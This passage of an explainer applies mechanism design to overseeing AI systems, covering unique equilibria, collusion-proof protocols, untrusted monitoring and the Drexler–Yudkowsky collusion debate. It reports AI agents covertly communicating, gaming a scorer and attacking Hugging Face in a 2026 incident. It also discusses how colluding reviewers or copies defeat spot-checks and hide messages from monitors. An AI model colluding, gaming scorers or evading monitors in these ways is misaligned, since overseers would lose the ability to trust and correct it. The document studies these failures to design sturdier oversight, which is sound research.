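| What the agent does | Average payoff if the other is careful | Average payoff if the other is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, doesn't check | 1.10 | 0.05 |
| Careful, checks | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| Careless, doesn't check | 1.05 | 0.53 |
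| Careless, checks | 0.95 | 1.18 |

Carelessness is never an agent's best choice, whatever it believes the other will do. In the only equilibrium, both agents are careful, neither checks, and nobody collects the bonus. The designer pays 4.2 in total. To get the same result with wages alone, it would have to pay one agent more than 4 and the other more than 2.

The bonus must depend on the project's success. Otherwise a careless agent could still profit by exposing the other agent. The overseer must therefore be able to recognise success and verify the proof of carelessness.

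### Making players move in turn

Some goals fail Maskin monotonicity, so no objection of the kind Alice and Bob have is available. One example is to sell a good at exactly what it is worth to the buyer, when both buyer and seller know its worth and the designer doesn't. Moore and Repullo showed in 1988 that a designer can still achieve such goals by having the players move in turn. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, work through a case in which the good is worth either 14 or 10:

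1. The buyer announces the quality. If it says "high", it pays 14 and the game ends.
2. If it says "low", the seller can accept 10, which ends the game, or challenge the announcement.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and can then buy the good for 6.
4. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives the 6 and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays the third party 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

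The reasoning runs backwards from the last step. If the good is worth 14, a challenged buyer gains 8 by accepting the offer and 7 on average by refusing, so it accepts. The seller then gets 15 from a challenge instead of 10, so it challenges. A buyer that lies therefore ends up with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, while an honest one gets 0.

If the good is worth 10, a challenged buyer gains 4 by accepting and 5 by refusing, so it refuses. The seller would then end up with −4 instead of 10, so it doesn't challenge an honest buyer. Any offer between 5 and 7 would separate the two cases.

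There is still a Nash equilibrium in which the buyer always says "low" and the seller never challenges. It depends on the buyer planning to refuse the offer of 6 even when the good is worth 14. This is an empty threat, because once the offer was made, the buyer would do better to accept it. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* excludes such threats by requiring each player's plan to be its best choice at every point in the game. Moore and Repullo's protocol has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium.

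The designer has to know both possible values to set the offer and the fine, and the buyer and seller have to know the true value. Aghion and colleagues prove that slight doubts about the true value can bring back a bad equilibrium. However, *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work*, by Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), presents two-stage protocols that withstand small doubts.

The order of moves also matters when one AI system checks another. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a trusted but weak *verifier* that has to answer yes-or-no questions. A stronger *prover* sends it evidence but always argues for "yes". The paper compares the orders in which the two can choose their strategies.

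| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| The verifier sees the question before choosing its strategy | It can choose "always yes" or "always no", whichever is right, and never learn to check evidence |
| The prover commits first | The prover does best by revealing nothing useful |
| Both commit at once, before seeing the question | A reliable equilibrium exists, but so does one in which the verifier ignores the prover |
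| The verifier commits first, before seeing the question | Every equilibrium is reliable |

Anil and colleagues assume that the verifier has some reliable way of checking, meaning that the right evidence can always convince it of a true "yes" and no evidence can convince it of a false one. If the verifier commits to this way of checking first, the prover can win only by sending sound evidence. A verifier that had committed to a less reliable way would gain by switching, so no equilibrium includes one. This is full rather than unique implementation, since many ways of checking may be equally reliable.

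*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) applied the approach to language models, with weaker assumptions about the rewards. The verifier again goes first, and it faces a prover whose role is sometimes to mislead it. Prover-estimator debate later reversed the order. The prover can safely go first in that protocol because an honest prover is sure of a reward, whereas Anil and colleagues' prover gains nothing by being informative if it goes first.

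*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) considers a setting in which several AI systems, each with its own bias, commit first and a user then questions them all. In its example, a doctor consults medical AI systems sponsored by different drug companies. Each system aims to improve the patient's health but also favours its sponsor's drugs. If every company has a system, these biases cancel out, so the average of the systems' aims is the patient's health.

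Suppose that some weighted average of the systems' payoffs matches the user's payoff to within ε, apart from a constant. Suppose also that any one system could tell the user everything needed to make the best decision. Then in *every* Nash equilibrium, the user's payoff is at most 2ε below what it would be with a perfectly aligned system.

If any one system switched to being fully informative, the user would make the best decision. In equilibrium no system gains by switching, so this switch wouldn't raise the weighted average of their payoffs either. That average is almost the same as the user's payoff, so the user must already be doing almost as well as possible.

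An equilibrium exists in this setting because if two systems are fully informative, neither can change the decision alone. The result is therefore approximate full implementation, though it covers only deviations by one system at a time. The designer doesn't need to know any system's bias, only that the biases roughly cancel. This may be a strong assumption for models with similar training, because if all the systems are biased in the same direction, every average of them is too.

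### Splitting one decision into many

It normally takes a large penalty to deter a lie that would gain a player a lot. Abreu and Matsushima found in 1992 that a small penalty can be enough if the protocol splits the decision into many parts.

In a similar example, two AI systems know whether a program is safe. Each values the program's release at 1 whether or not it is safe, while the overseer wants to release it only if it is safe. Each system submits a first report and 100 numbered reports, all at once.

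- The first reports don't affect the release. The overseer investigates occasionally and pays for an accurate first report.
- Each pair of numbered reports adds one percentage point to the chance of release if both say "safe".
- A system loses 0.02 if it is the first to contradict the other's first report. If both do so at the same number, both lose 0.02. Every contradiction also costs a negligible amount.

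The investigations make both systems' initial reports honest. Suppose the program is unsafe and a system is considering a lie in report 1. If the other system also lies there, the lie gains 0.01, but honesty would avoid a penalty of 0.02, because the other system alone would then be the first to contradict its initial report. If the other system is honest in report 1, the lie gains nothing, since both must say "safe" to raise the chance of release. So neither system lies in report 1. Once both can rely on that, the same reasoning applies to report 2, and so on up to report 100. A penalty of 0.02 therefore deters lying in all 100 reports, which would gain 1 in total.

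Abreu and Matsushima's own protocols don't need investigations. They give the first reports a small chance of affecting the outcome, through choices that players rank differently in different states. Economists call this *virtual implementation* because the outcome is wrong with some small probability. According to the summary of their results in *Informed Principal Problems in Bilateral Trading* (2019), this works for any goal if the players know the state. If the players have private information, it works for any incentive-compatible goal that meets a weak further condition.

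The guarantee is approximate, but it doesn't require the players to expect any particular equilibrium. They only have to avoid dominated strategies and trust one another to do the same. The designer has to know how the players' preferences vary with the state and roughly how much they could gain by lying. The example also takes about a hundred steps of reasoning, far more than people usually manage.

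### A small preference for honesty

Even if a model's trained preference for honesty is too weak to outweigh a reward, it can determine what the model does when the rewards are equal.

In *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, Dutta and Sen (2011) call a player *partially honest* if it strictly prefers the truth whenever lying wouldn't get it a better outcome. Partial honesty wouldn't help much if reviewers are paid for matching reports, because when everyone else always reports "fine", a reviewer who deviates loses the full reward. But under Dasgupta and Ghosh's correction for chance agreement, that reviewer loses nothing on average, so even the slightest preference for honesty eliminates the "always fine" equilibrium.

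The correction doesn't rule out inversion, in which a reviewer who alone switched to honest reporting would go from earning 0.32 to losing 0.32. It also doesn't stop two reviewers from basing their reports on whether the code has comments. A designer could expose both problems by combining the correction with a few known answers.

Dutta and Sen prove a much broader result for players who all know the state. With at least three players, one partially honest player is enough to achieve any goal that satisfies *no veto power*, and the designer doesn't need to know which player it is. No veto power means the designer accepts any outcome that all players, or all but one, rank first.

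Suppose everyone tells the same lie. The protocol ignores a single dissenter, so the partially honest player can tell the truth without changing the outcome, and does. Any of the others can now deviate too and start a contest whose winner picks the outcome. They will all refrain only if the current outcome is already their favourite, and in that case the no-veto-power condition ensures that the designer accepts it. An earlier version, *Nash implementation with partially honest individuals* (2009), extends the result to a player with only a tiny chance of being partially honest.

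This is full implementation, but the contest is a weak point. The player who names the highest number typically wins, and it is hard to imagine training AI systems on such a game. If every player is partially honest, the designer does not need the contest. Under a further condition on the players' preferences, Dutta and Sen can then make honesty strictly dominant for any goal.

Kartik, Tercieux and Holden showed in 2014 that a small preference for honesty can also make simple protocols work with only two steps of reasoning. A code-review version might pay Reviewer 1 a flat amount and pay Reviewer 2 for matching Reviewer 1. Reviewer 1 gains nothing by lying, so its small preference for honesty is enough to make it honest. Reviewer 2 then does best by being honest too. The honest equilibrium is therefore unique, even though the overseer never checks any code.

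The designer has to be right that Reviewer 1 prefers honesty strongly enough to make the effort of reading the code. In the candy experiment, only two-thirds of the workers on flat pay were honest throughout. Language models may be honest more often, but a model with goals of its own that favor misleading the overseer isn't partially honest.

### Payments that cancel out under honesty

Whitmeyer shows that a designer who can pay players freely can often remove bad equilibria without adding messages or moves. The designer starts with a protocol in which each player strictly prefers to be honest if the others are honest, then adds side payments that average zero when everyone is honest but not when someone is dishonest.

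Suppose two players each report "high" or "low", and honest players would give each report equally often. In a side bet, Player 2 pays Player 1 some amount if their reports match, and Player 1 pays Player 2 the same amount if they differ. If Player 2 always said "low", Player 1 would too, and Player 2 would then want to switch to "high". With this bet, the players' strategies are stable only if both reports are equally common, as they are when the players are honest.

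Whitmeyer assumes that the players' information is independent and that each player's payoff depends only on its own information, the outcome and its payments. The others' strategies then affect a player only through how often they send each report. When side payments are large enough to push those frequencies close to what they would be under honest reporting, honesty is each player's best reply. So for any equilibrium of any protocol, the designer can build a protocol whose only equilibrium is truthful and gives the designer a payoff arbitrarily close to the original.

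The code reviewers don't meet these assumptions, because their findings are correlated. A side payment has to be above 0.5 to eliminate the "always fine" equilibrium, but honest reporting remains an equilibrium only if the payment is below 0.5. The overseer could avoid this conflict by basing the side payments on reports about two different pieces of code, where honest findings are independent. A payment above 0.5 then eliminates "always fine" without affecting the honest equilibrium. But inversion remains an equilibrium, because it leaves the frequencies unchanged.

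### Rewards designed for AI agents

Bergemann and colleagues construct two sets of rewards for AI agents with unknown biases. The agents both report and act, and the human wants each action to match a state that only the agents can see.

In the first construction, two agents each choose a number. The human wants both numbers to equal the state θ, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors. Agent 1 prefers θ + b₁ and Agent 2 prefers θ + b₂. The human doesn't know the biases b₁ and b₂, but knows a rule that links them, under which a larger b₁ means a smaller b₂. If the biases are 0.3 and −0.3 and each agent chooses the number it prefers, the loss is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18.

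The human can reduce this loss by *coupling* the rewards, so that each agent's reward depends on the gap between the two actions. A setting η controls how strongly it does so. Bergemann and colleagues prove in their Proposition 8 that for every η above zero there is exactly one Nash equilibrium, with actions

a₁ = θ − (η/2)(b₂ − b₁) and a₂ = θ + (η/2)(b₂ − b₁).

With η = 0.1, the agents choose θ + 0.03 and θ − 0.03. The loss is 2 × 0.03² = 0.0018, a hundredth of what it was. A smaller η reduces the loss further.

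If the human knows that the biases are exactly opposite, the coupled reward is a penalty on disagreement. With η = 0.1, each agent loses 4.5 times the square of the gap between their numbers. Rewarding the code reviewers for agreement produced several equilibria because their payoffs did not depend on what they agreed on, but these agents' payoffs do. The agents' incentives to move up and down balance only around θ. If both settled on the same number above θ, Agent 2 would gain more by moving down than Agent 1 would by moving up.

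For other rules linking the biases, the rewards are more complicated. In equilibrium, the gap divided by η equals b₂ − b₁, so both biases can be worked out from this difference and the known rule. The rewards use these biases to correct each agent's incentives.

So the equilibrium is unique, but the outcome is only approximate. The weak point is the rule linking the agents' biases. If the human assumes the biases are opposite but they are actually 0.3 and −0.1, the agents settle on θ + 0.12 and θ + 0.08. If both are 0.3, the penalty has no effect and the loss stays at 0.18. Bergemann and colleagues consider it an open problem how best to couple rewards without such a rule.

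In the second construction, a weak monitor chooses the rewards for a stronger system. The state θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The stronger system will see θ, and its preferred action is θ + b. The monitor can't see θ but knows the bias b, perhaps from reading the stronger system's reasoning. The monitor has its own bias w, so its preferred action is θ + w.

Suppose b = 0.3 and w = 0.1. If the monitor could choose any reward schedule, it would correct only 0.2 of the stronger system's bias. The action would be θ + 0.1, which is the monitor's optimum, and the human's loss would be 0.01.

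The human therefore restricts the monitor to a menu with one schedule for each bias it might claim to have seen. Each schedule has three parts:

- Between 0 and 1, it exactly offsets the claimed bias.
- It allows two extreme actions, one far above this range and one far below, with carefully chosen rewards.
- It forbids everything else.

If the monitor reports the bias honestly, the stronger system behaves as if it had no bias and chooses θ. If the monitor claims that the bias is 0.2, the stronger system still has 0.1 of its bias left and aims for θ + 0.1. When θ is above 0.9, this target is above 1, and the rewards are set so that the stronger system jumps to the high extreme, say 1.8. If the monitor overstates the bias, the stronger system aims below θ and jumps to the low extreme when θ is small.

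These extremes raise the monitor's loss much more than a small error does. Its average squared loss is 0.01 if it is honest. If it understates the bias by 0.1, its loss is zero 90% of the time, but the other 10% raises its average loss to about 0.056. Proposition 10 shows that honesty is the monitor's only best choice from the menu, and that the stronger system's best action is then θ, except in cases with probability zero.

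The human doesn't need to know w, only an upper limit on its size. If the limit is 0.1, the high extreme has to be above about 1.56. But the human does need to know the form of the stronger system's preferences to set the rewards. The monitor also has to read the bias correctly, because an honest misreading by 0.1 would trigger the extreme actions just as often as a lie.

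## Why a unique equilibrium does not by itself prevent collusion

The methods in the previous section remove bad equilibria by changing what each player can gain by changing strategy alone. They don't cover players who change their strategies together, and two players can sometimes both gain by jointly abandoning a protocol's only equilibrium.

### Two reviewers who compare notes

The spot-checked code reviewers are an example. The overseer checks 5% of the code and pays 24 for each correct report on it. On the rest, it pays 1 for matching reports. This bonus is just large enough to make honesty dominant, so the honest equilibrium is unique, and each reviewer earns on average

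0.95 × 0.82 + 0.05 × 24 × 0.9 = 1.86.

Now suppose the reviewers tell each other what they found before they report, and both file Reviewer 1's finding. Their reports always match and are still right 90% of the time, so each earns

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 24 × 0.9 = 2.03.

The overseer believes it has two opinions when it has only one. If it receives the report "flawed" twice, the chance of a flaw is 90%, not the 98.8% it assumes, so it is wrong roughly eight times as often as it expects.

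Dominance doesn't prevent this because it depends on each reviewer knowing only its own finding, which is right nine times in ten. Once the reviewers compare findings and disagree, each finding is equally likely to be right. Reviewer 2 then loses no accuracy by filing its colleague's finding and gains the matching payment. Neither reviewer has a reason to break the arrangement, so nobody has to enforce it.

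A larger accuracy bonus wouldn't help, because the arrangement is worth about 0.17 (0.95 × 0.18) to each reviewer per piece of code regardless of the bonus. Replacing the matching payment with flat pay would remove that gain, but if inspecting code takes effort, one reviewer could still inspect while the other copies.

The overseer might notice that the reviewers never disagree. Honest reviewers with independent errors would agree on 20 pieces of code in a row only about 2% of the time. But honest reviewers that share most of their errors would also rarely disagree, so their constant agreement doesn't establish collusion.

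### Equilibria that resist joint deviations

In 1959, Robert Aumann defined an equilibrium as *strong* if no group of players can change strategies together so that every member gains. Moreno and Wooders (1996) explain that this test is too demanding for many purposes because it rejects an equilibrium even if some members of the group would abandon the new plan.

*Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) proposes a weaker test for players who can talk freely but can't make binding promises. An equilibrium is *coalition-proof* if no group can gain by switching to a self-enforcing plan. A plan is self-enforcing if no smaller group within the group that adopts it would gain by a further self-enforcing change.

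In a two-player protocol, a joint plan is self-enforcing only if it is an equilibrium, so a unique equilibrium is coalition-proof. Uniqueness therefore protects the overseer from collusion between two players who would each break an agreement whenever that benefited them.

However, this protection applies only to the game the designer analysed. If the reviewers can't share findings, honesty is even a strong equilibrium, because no other pair of strategies gives them a higher total. The next best pair, in which both give the same report about everything, would give each of them 1.55. But sharing findings gives them strategies that the original game didn't include.

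Both tests apply to a single equilibrium, while full implementation concerns all of them. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's correction for chance agreement, honesty is a strong equilibrium for reviewers who can't share findings, but always reporting "fine" is also an equilibrium. An overseer worried about both collusion and unwanted equilibria therefore needs a guarantee against each.

The tests also leave out payments between the players. *Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (Laffont and Martimort, 1997) studies players who each have private information but can still collude by signing a *side contract*, under which an outside party asks them what they know, tells them what to report and moves money between them. A protocol is *collusion-proof* if such contracts can't defeat it.

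| Guarantee | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Full implementation | Any equilibrium with a bad outcome |
| Strong equilibrium | Any joint deviation from which every member gains |
| Coalition-proof equilibrium | Any such deviation that its members would keep to |
| Collusion-proof protocol | Any feasible side contract that leaves the overseer worse off |

### What side payments change

The coupled rewards designed by Bergemann and colleagues show why payments matter. Suppose the two agents' biases are 0.3 and −0.6, and η, which sets how strongly the rewards are coupled, is 0.1. In the unique equilibrium, the agents choose the numbers θ + 0.045 and θ − 0.045 instead of the human's preferred θ, so the human's loss is 2 × 0.045² ≈ 0.004.

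Now suppose the agents maximise their total payoff instead. If D is the gap between their numbers, the two rewards add up to (1 − 1/η)D², or −9D² in this case. Write x₁ and x₂ for the distances of the two numbers from θ. The pair then maximises

−(x₁ − 0.3)² − (x₂ + 0.6)² − 9(x₂ − x₁)².

The best choice is x₁ = −0.126 and x₂ = −0.174. The human then loses about 0.046, which is 11 times the equilibrium loss but only a tenth of the 0.45 the human would lose without coupled rewards.

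The equilibrium is accurate because the agents oppose each other. When they pool their payoffs, they want their numbers to be close together and near the average of their preferred numbers, θ − 0.15. A smaller η doesn't help. Reducing it to 0.01 cuts the equilibrium loss to 0.00004, but the human still loses 0.045 when the agents collude. If the biases were 0.3 and −0.3, their average would be zero, and collusion would bring both numbers closer to θ than the equilibrium does.

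If the human knows that Agent 2's bias is always −2 times Agent 1's and sets the rewards accordingly, collusion raises the pair's total payoff by 0.06. Agent 2 gains 0.16 and Agent 1 loses 0.10, so Agent 1 will cooperate only if it receives a side payment or cares about the total.

Even without payments, the agents can both gain by moving to θ + 0.025 and θ − 0.025, so the equilibrium isn't strong. This move also helps the human, because any change that benefits both agents without a payment brings both numbers closer to θ. The harm in this example comes entirely from the agents' ability to compensate each other or their willingness to act in their joint interest.

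### Making collusion pointless

*Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) gives the example of a buyer hiring one of two suppliers for a job. Each supplier knows only its own cost, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the lower bidder wins and receives the other's bid, the buyer pays 2/3 on average. But the suppliers can agree beforehand which of them will win and have the other bid 1, so that the buyer pays 1. A designer can sometimes arrange the payments so that players have nothing to gain from such a side contract.

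In Che and Kim's alternative, the buyer pays a fixed 2/3 to the *losing* bidder, who pays the winner its bid to do the job. The bidding game has a unique equilibrium, in which the cheaper supplier wins. The buyer pays 2/3 regardless of what the suppliers agree between themselves, so together they keep 2/3 minus the cost of the job. They can't increase that amount by colluding, because the cheaper supplier already does the job.

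Che and Kim prove a general version for risk-neutral players whose private information is independent. For any average payoff the designer could get without collusion, there is a protocol that guarantees the same average payoff under every feasible side contract. The players may still collude, but the designer is no worse off if they do.

The proof relies partly on each colluder having information the others lack. To change the outcome, the colluders have to share this information honestly, but the rewards needed to make each player honest would exceed the gains from the new outcome. AI systems that could inspect one another's reasoning might not have this problem.

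The result is hard to apply to the code reviewers for other reasons. Their findings are correlated, and Che and Kim's method fails for two players with correlated information, though it works for three or more under reasonable conditions. The model also assumes that the designer's payoff depends on the decision and the payments, not directly on what the players know. That assumption suits a buyer who knows what a finished job is worth, but not an overseer that approves a program without knowing whether it is safe.

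In *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, Laffont and Martimort (2000) found that correlation makes collusion costly to prevent in their two-player model. Without collusion, a designer can exploit even a slight correlation by offering large enough rewards, as peer scoring does, but a slight correlation is worth little once the players can collude. The cost of preventing collusion disappears again as the correlation becomes almost perfect.

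Bergemann and colleagues' peer-scoring example has the same weakness. The agents each score more if both always report H than if both tell the truth. This plan isn't an equilibrium, but two agents that could make a binding agreement would follow it, and larger scores would only increase their gain from colluding.

### Copies, readable code and outside aims

Economic models usually assume that players decide separately, but copies of one model with the same prompt may not. The reasoning that leads one copy to change its strategy will probably lead the others to change theirs, so it makes little sense to ask what one copy would gain by changing alone.

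Under plain payment for matching reports, two such copies would compare the 0.82 they earn by being honest with the 1 they earn by always reporting "fine". Random checks can remove this incentive to collude fairly easily. If the overseer checks 5% of the code, any bonus above 8.55 makes honesty better for the two copies together, whereas making the honest equilibrium unique requires a bonus above 23.75. However, copies are also likely to make the same mistakes, and if they care about the same things, they don't need side payments.

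Players that can read one another's code can also make commitments that people can't. Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this in 2004 with a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. He showed that this creates new equilibria, even in games that otherwise have only one. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player always does better by defecting, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and defects otherwise. If both submit this program, both cooperate, and neither gains by submitting a different one.

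The agents with coupled rewards could do the same. Each submits a program that checks whether the other program is identical. If it is, the agents choose the numbers that maximise their total payoff, and Agent 2 compensates Agent 1 with something worth 0.13. If it isn't, each chooses its usual equilibrium number. Both agents gain about 0.03 by colluding, and an agent that submits a different program can't do better than its original equilibrium payoff, so colluding is an equilibrium. Bergemann and colleagues' uniqueness proof remains correct, but it applies to agents that can't condition their numbers on each other's code.

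*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists this as an open problem. It suggests that AI systems might make their commitments credible by sharing code or reasoning, and that subgame-perfect equilibrium may be too narrow for such systems. It also calls for a precise definition of the independence between models that oversight protocols rely on. Having different developers isn't enough to make models independent if they share training data or can verify each other's promises.

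Finally, the systems may want something the protocol doesn't pay for. Suppose both spot-checked reviewers have seen a flaw, know that the other has seen it too, and would like it to go unnoticed. If both report "fine", their reports still match, and each gives up an average of

0.05 × 24 × (0.988 − 0.012) = 1.17

in accuracy pay. They will lie if getting the flaw past the overseer is worth more than that to each of them. The overseer could raise the bonus, but it would have to know roughly how much they want the flaw to survive. Debate has the same problem, because two debaters who can't both gain reward might still both prefer a false verdict.

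### Drexler and Yudkowsky on collusion

Researchers have long disagreed about whether advanced AI systems would collude when their designers set them against one another. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that setting systems against one another stops working once they can reason about each other's code. He thinks any group of sufficiently intelligent agents could probably behave as a single agent.

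Yudkowsky imagines one AI that designs an advanced technology and another that checks the design, each secretly pursuing its own aim. The designer commits to sharing its gains with any checker that approves the design. A capable enough checker could verify this commitment, but a human could neither verify it nor join in. Yudkowsky therefore expects that many superintelligent systems would cooperate with each other and not with humanity.

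Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that developers can readily avoid collusion, and returned to the subject in a 2022 essay, *Applying superintelligence without collusion*. He considers it a mistake to assume that several superintelligent-level systems would inevitably act as one, because whether they collude depends on conditions that developers can largely control. Collusion is easier for a few similar systems that know a lot about each other and interact repeatedly. It is fragile among many different systems with unequal knowledge and competing roles, especially if each handles a single question and keeps no memory of earlier ones. A deception that needs every system's cooperation can fail if just one gains by exposing it.

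The two arguments differ mainly over whether those conditions would hold. If the systems can verify commitments, a large group could commit to sharing its gains with every member, including the one that Drexler hopes will expose the others. If they can't, each member runs the risk that another will defect first. Drexler's proposal also requires the systems to differ, and models that make the same mistakes may not differ enough.

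Later work on AI control is more cautious than Drexler but doesn't treat collusion as unbeatable. In 2023, Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues proposed that a developer could use an untrusted model to monitor a copy of itself. The developer mixes deliberately flawed code into the work the monitor checks, and a monitor that approves this code reveals that it is colluding. The developer can then catch collusion without knowing the models' aims, as long as the monitor can't distinguish the planted code from its copy's real output.

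### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart worked together during tests on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were unintentionally impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the nonprofit evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents had worked out how to communicate through a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13.

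At first, the agents mostly asked one another for help. They soon began running large joint projects to trick the automated scorer, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents already established on the message board, more than 90% joined the attack.

Much of this fits self-interest. Each agent wanted a passing score, and a general way to cheat would have helped them all. A few agents traded favours, which works like a side payment. But some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for what they called the "collective". Wijk and colleagues found that agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left, and sometimes put heavy pressure on them. One recruiter argued that its target had already spoiled its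 own chances and so had no score to lose. Some of these agents may therefore have thought they were giving up little, but a protocol that relies on each agent to protect its own score would still have been vulnerable.

The agents were far from a perfect coalition. They sometimes clashed, and by July 13 they hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer. They were also a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, though most of the others may never have found the message board.

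The incident gives some support to each side of the older dispute. The agents coordinated through explicit messages, without the verified commitments that Yudkowsky describes, and they were much less capable than the systems he has in mind. They also met few of Drexler's conditions. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post with the same title, says that a single internal model was the main one involved and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The agents had similar tasks, worked for days and could build on a shared record. The isolation that OpenAI had relied on failed.

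An overseer that uses several reviewers should test whether they can communicate, because the spot-check guarantee depends on whether they can. In a separate case, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on an old public wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents appear to have pooled answers to a web research task, much as the two reviewers did when they filed a single finding. Agents may also coordinate without leaving an obvious record. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* cites studies in which language models exchanged information hidden in ordinary-looking text, where an overseer couldn't detect it.

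Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to go through the data, although that model had taken part in the incident. They didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

### Collusion in repeated markets

Players can also collude without a side contract or any communication if they meet repeatedly. Suppose two firms choose how much of a good to produce, production is free, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they meet once, the only equilibrium is for each to produce 4 and earn 16. If each produced 3, each would earn 18, but either could then earn 20.25 by producing 4.5 instead.

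If the firms expect to meet again, each can hold its output at 3 for as long as the other does, and return to 4 for good if the other cheats. Cheating raises a firm's profit by 2.25 once, then lowers it by 2 in every later round. Holding output at 3 is therefore an equilibrium whenever the chance of another round is above about 53%. Similarly, a proof that one round of an oversight protocol has a unique equilibrium doesn't rule out collusion when the same AI systems play many rounds and remember what happened.

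Language models can reach collusive outcomes in practice. *Institutional AI* tested pairs of models as competing firms in repeated markets with several goods, where they could collude by dividing the goods between them. It compared three conditions across six pairings, with 90 runs per condition. Without intervention, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs. Adding a written ban to the models' prompts produced no reliable improvement. When the experimenters instead published a set of rules and automatically penalised firms when there was evidence of coordination, the rate fell to 5.6%.

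This is encouraging evidence that enforced penalties work better than instructions, but the experimenters had public data on output and prices, in which collusion left a recognisable pattern. An overseer often lacks such clear evidence. When two reviewers file the same finding, it is less clear whether they colluded.

Competition authorities offer immunity to the first firm that confesses to a hidden agreement, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* suggests doing the same for AI agents. The reward must exceed what the agent expects to gain by staying silent. For the spot-checked reviewers, who each gain 0.17 per piece of code, that gain could be as much as 171 over the next 1,000 pieces, though less if each fears that the other will confess first.

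That fear depends on the agents making separate decisions. If two copies always decide alike, neither can expect to confess while the other stays silent. They will both stay silent if the penalty for confessing second is larger than the reward for confessing first. The penalty may also be hard to enforce, because a developer can easily copy, slightly modify or restart an agent, and it isn't clear when the result counts as a new agent with a clean record.

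## What uniqueness costs and when it breaks down

Even when AI systems can't collude, a protocol with a single equilibrium can be worse for the overseer than one that has a good equilibrium but may also have others. It may need larger rewards, or players who know the facts for certain. Some single-equilibrium protocols depend on threats that would do real damage if a player made a mistake, and others reject correct answers.

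### Paying identical agents differently

In the earlier joint project, careful work costs an agent 1 and careless work succeeds only half the time. Wages of just over 2 for each agent make it an equilibrium for both to be careful. Making that the only equilibrium requires a wage of just over 4 for one agent and just over 2 for the other.

Winter (2024), in *Incentives and Discrimination*, sets out the general result, which dates from 2004. With three agents, the cheapest payments that leave joint care as the only equilibrium are just over 8, 4 and 2:

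- If the other two agents are careless, careful work raises the chance of success from 1/8 to 1/4. An agent needs a payment of 8 to make that worth a cost of 1.
- Once one agent is sure to be careful, another can raise the chance from 1/4 to 1/2, so it needs 4.
- The last agent can count on both of the others. It raises the chance from 1/2 to 1 and needs 2.

Total pay is 14 under unique implementation, compared with 6 under partial implementation. Equal pay would be even more expensive, because all three agents could still be careless in equilibrium unless each earned more than 8. Differences between the agents explain almost none of the inequality in pay. In Winter's example, their costs are 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, and their payments are 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004.

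This happens when one agent's care makes another's more valuable, as when agents build different parts of the same program. But when two reviewers look for the same flaw, one reviewer's care adds less if the other is also careful. Winter shows that equal pay can be optimal in such cases.

The cost falls if the agents work in turn and can see whether earlier agents were careful. One careless agent would then lead all later agents to be careless too, so the early agents have a strong reason to take care. In the three-agent example, payments of about 1.14, 1.33 and 2, totaling 4.48, are enough. Winter also notes that the low, equal payments of 2 suffice if the agents can plan together. Each agent earns 0.25 when all are careless and 1 when all are careful, so they would agree to be careful. The ability to coordinate, which let the code reviewers collude, helps the overseer here.

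Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2021), in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, reduce the cost by keeping each agent's pay private. For two agents, their scheme could work like this:

1. The overseer secretly picks a leader and draws a number from 1 to 100. It gives the leader that number and the other agent the next number up, without telling either which role it has.
2. An agent with number 1 knows that it is the leader. The overseer offers it just over 4, so it is careful whatever the other agent does.
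3. An agent with number 2 thinks the other is equally likely to have number 1 or number 3. It can count on number 1 to be careful. Even if number 3 is careless, careful work raises the chance of success by ½ × ½ + ½ × ¼ = 3/8 on average, so a payment just over 2.67 is enough.
4. An agent with number 3 can now count on number 2, and the same reasoning continues up to number 100. An agent with number 101 knows that the other is careful and needs just over 2.

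Nearly every agent therefore gets the same offer of 2.67. The saving grows quickly with the number of agents:

| Agents | Total pay for one good equilibrium | Total pay for uniqueness, private offers | Total pay for uniqueness, public offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5.33 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 10.29 | 14 |
| 10 | 20 | 100.1 | 2,046 |

The scheme fails if agents can show one another proof of their terms. Halac and colleagues find that the overseer can then do no better than with public offers. AI agents that can read each other's prompts or pass messages could easily share such proof.

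Park and Song's bonus for exposing a careless colleague reduces the total cost almost to that of partial implementation, as long as the agents can obtain proof that the overseer can verify.

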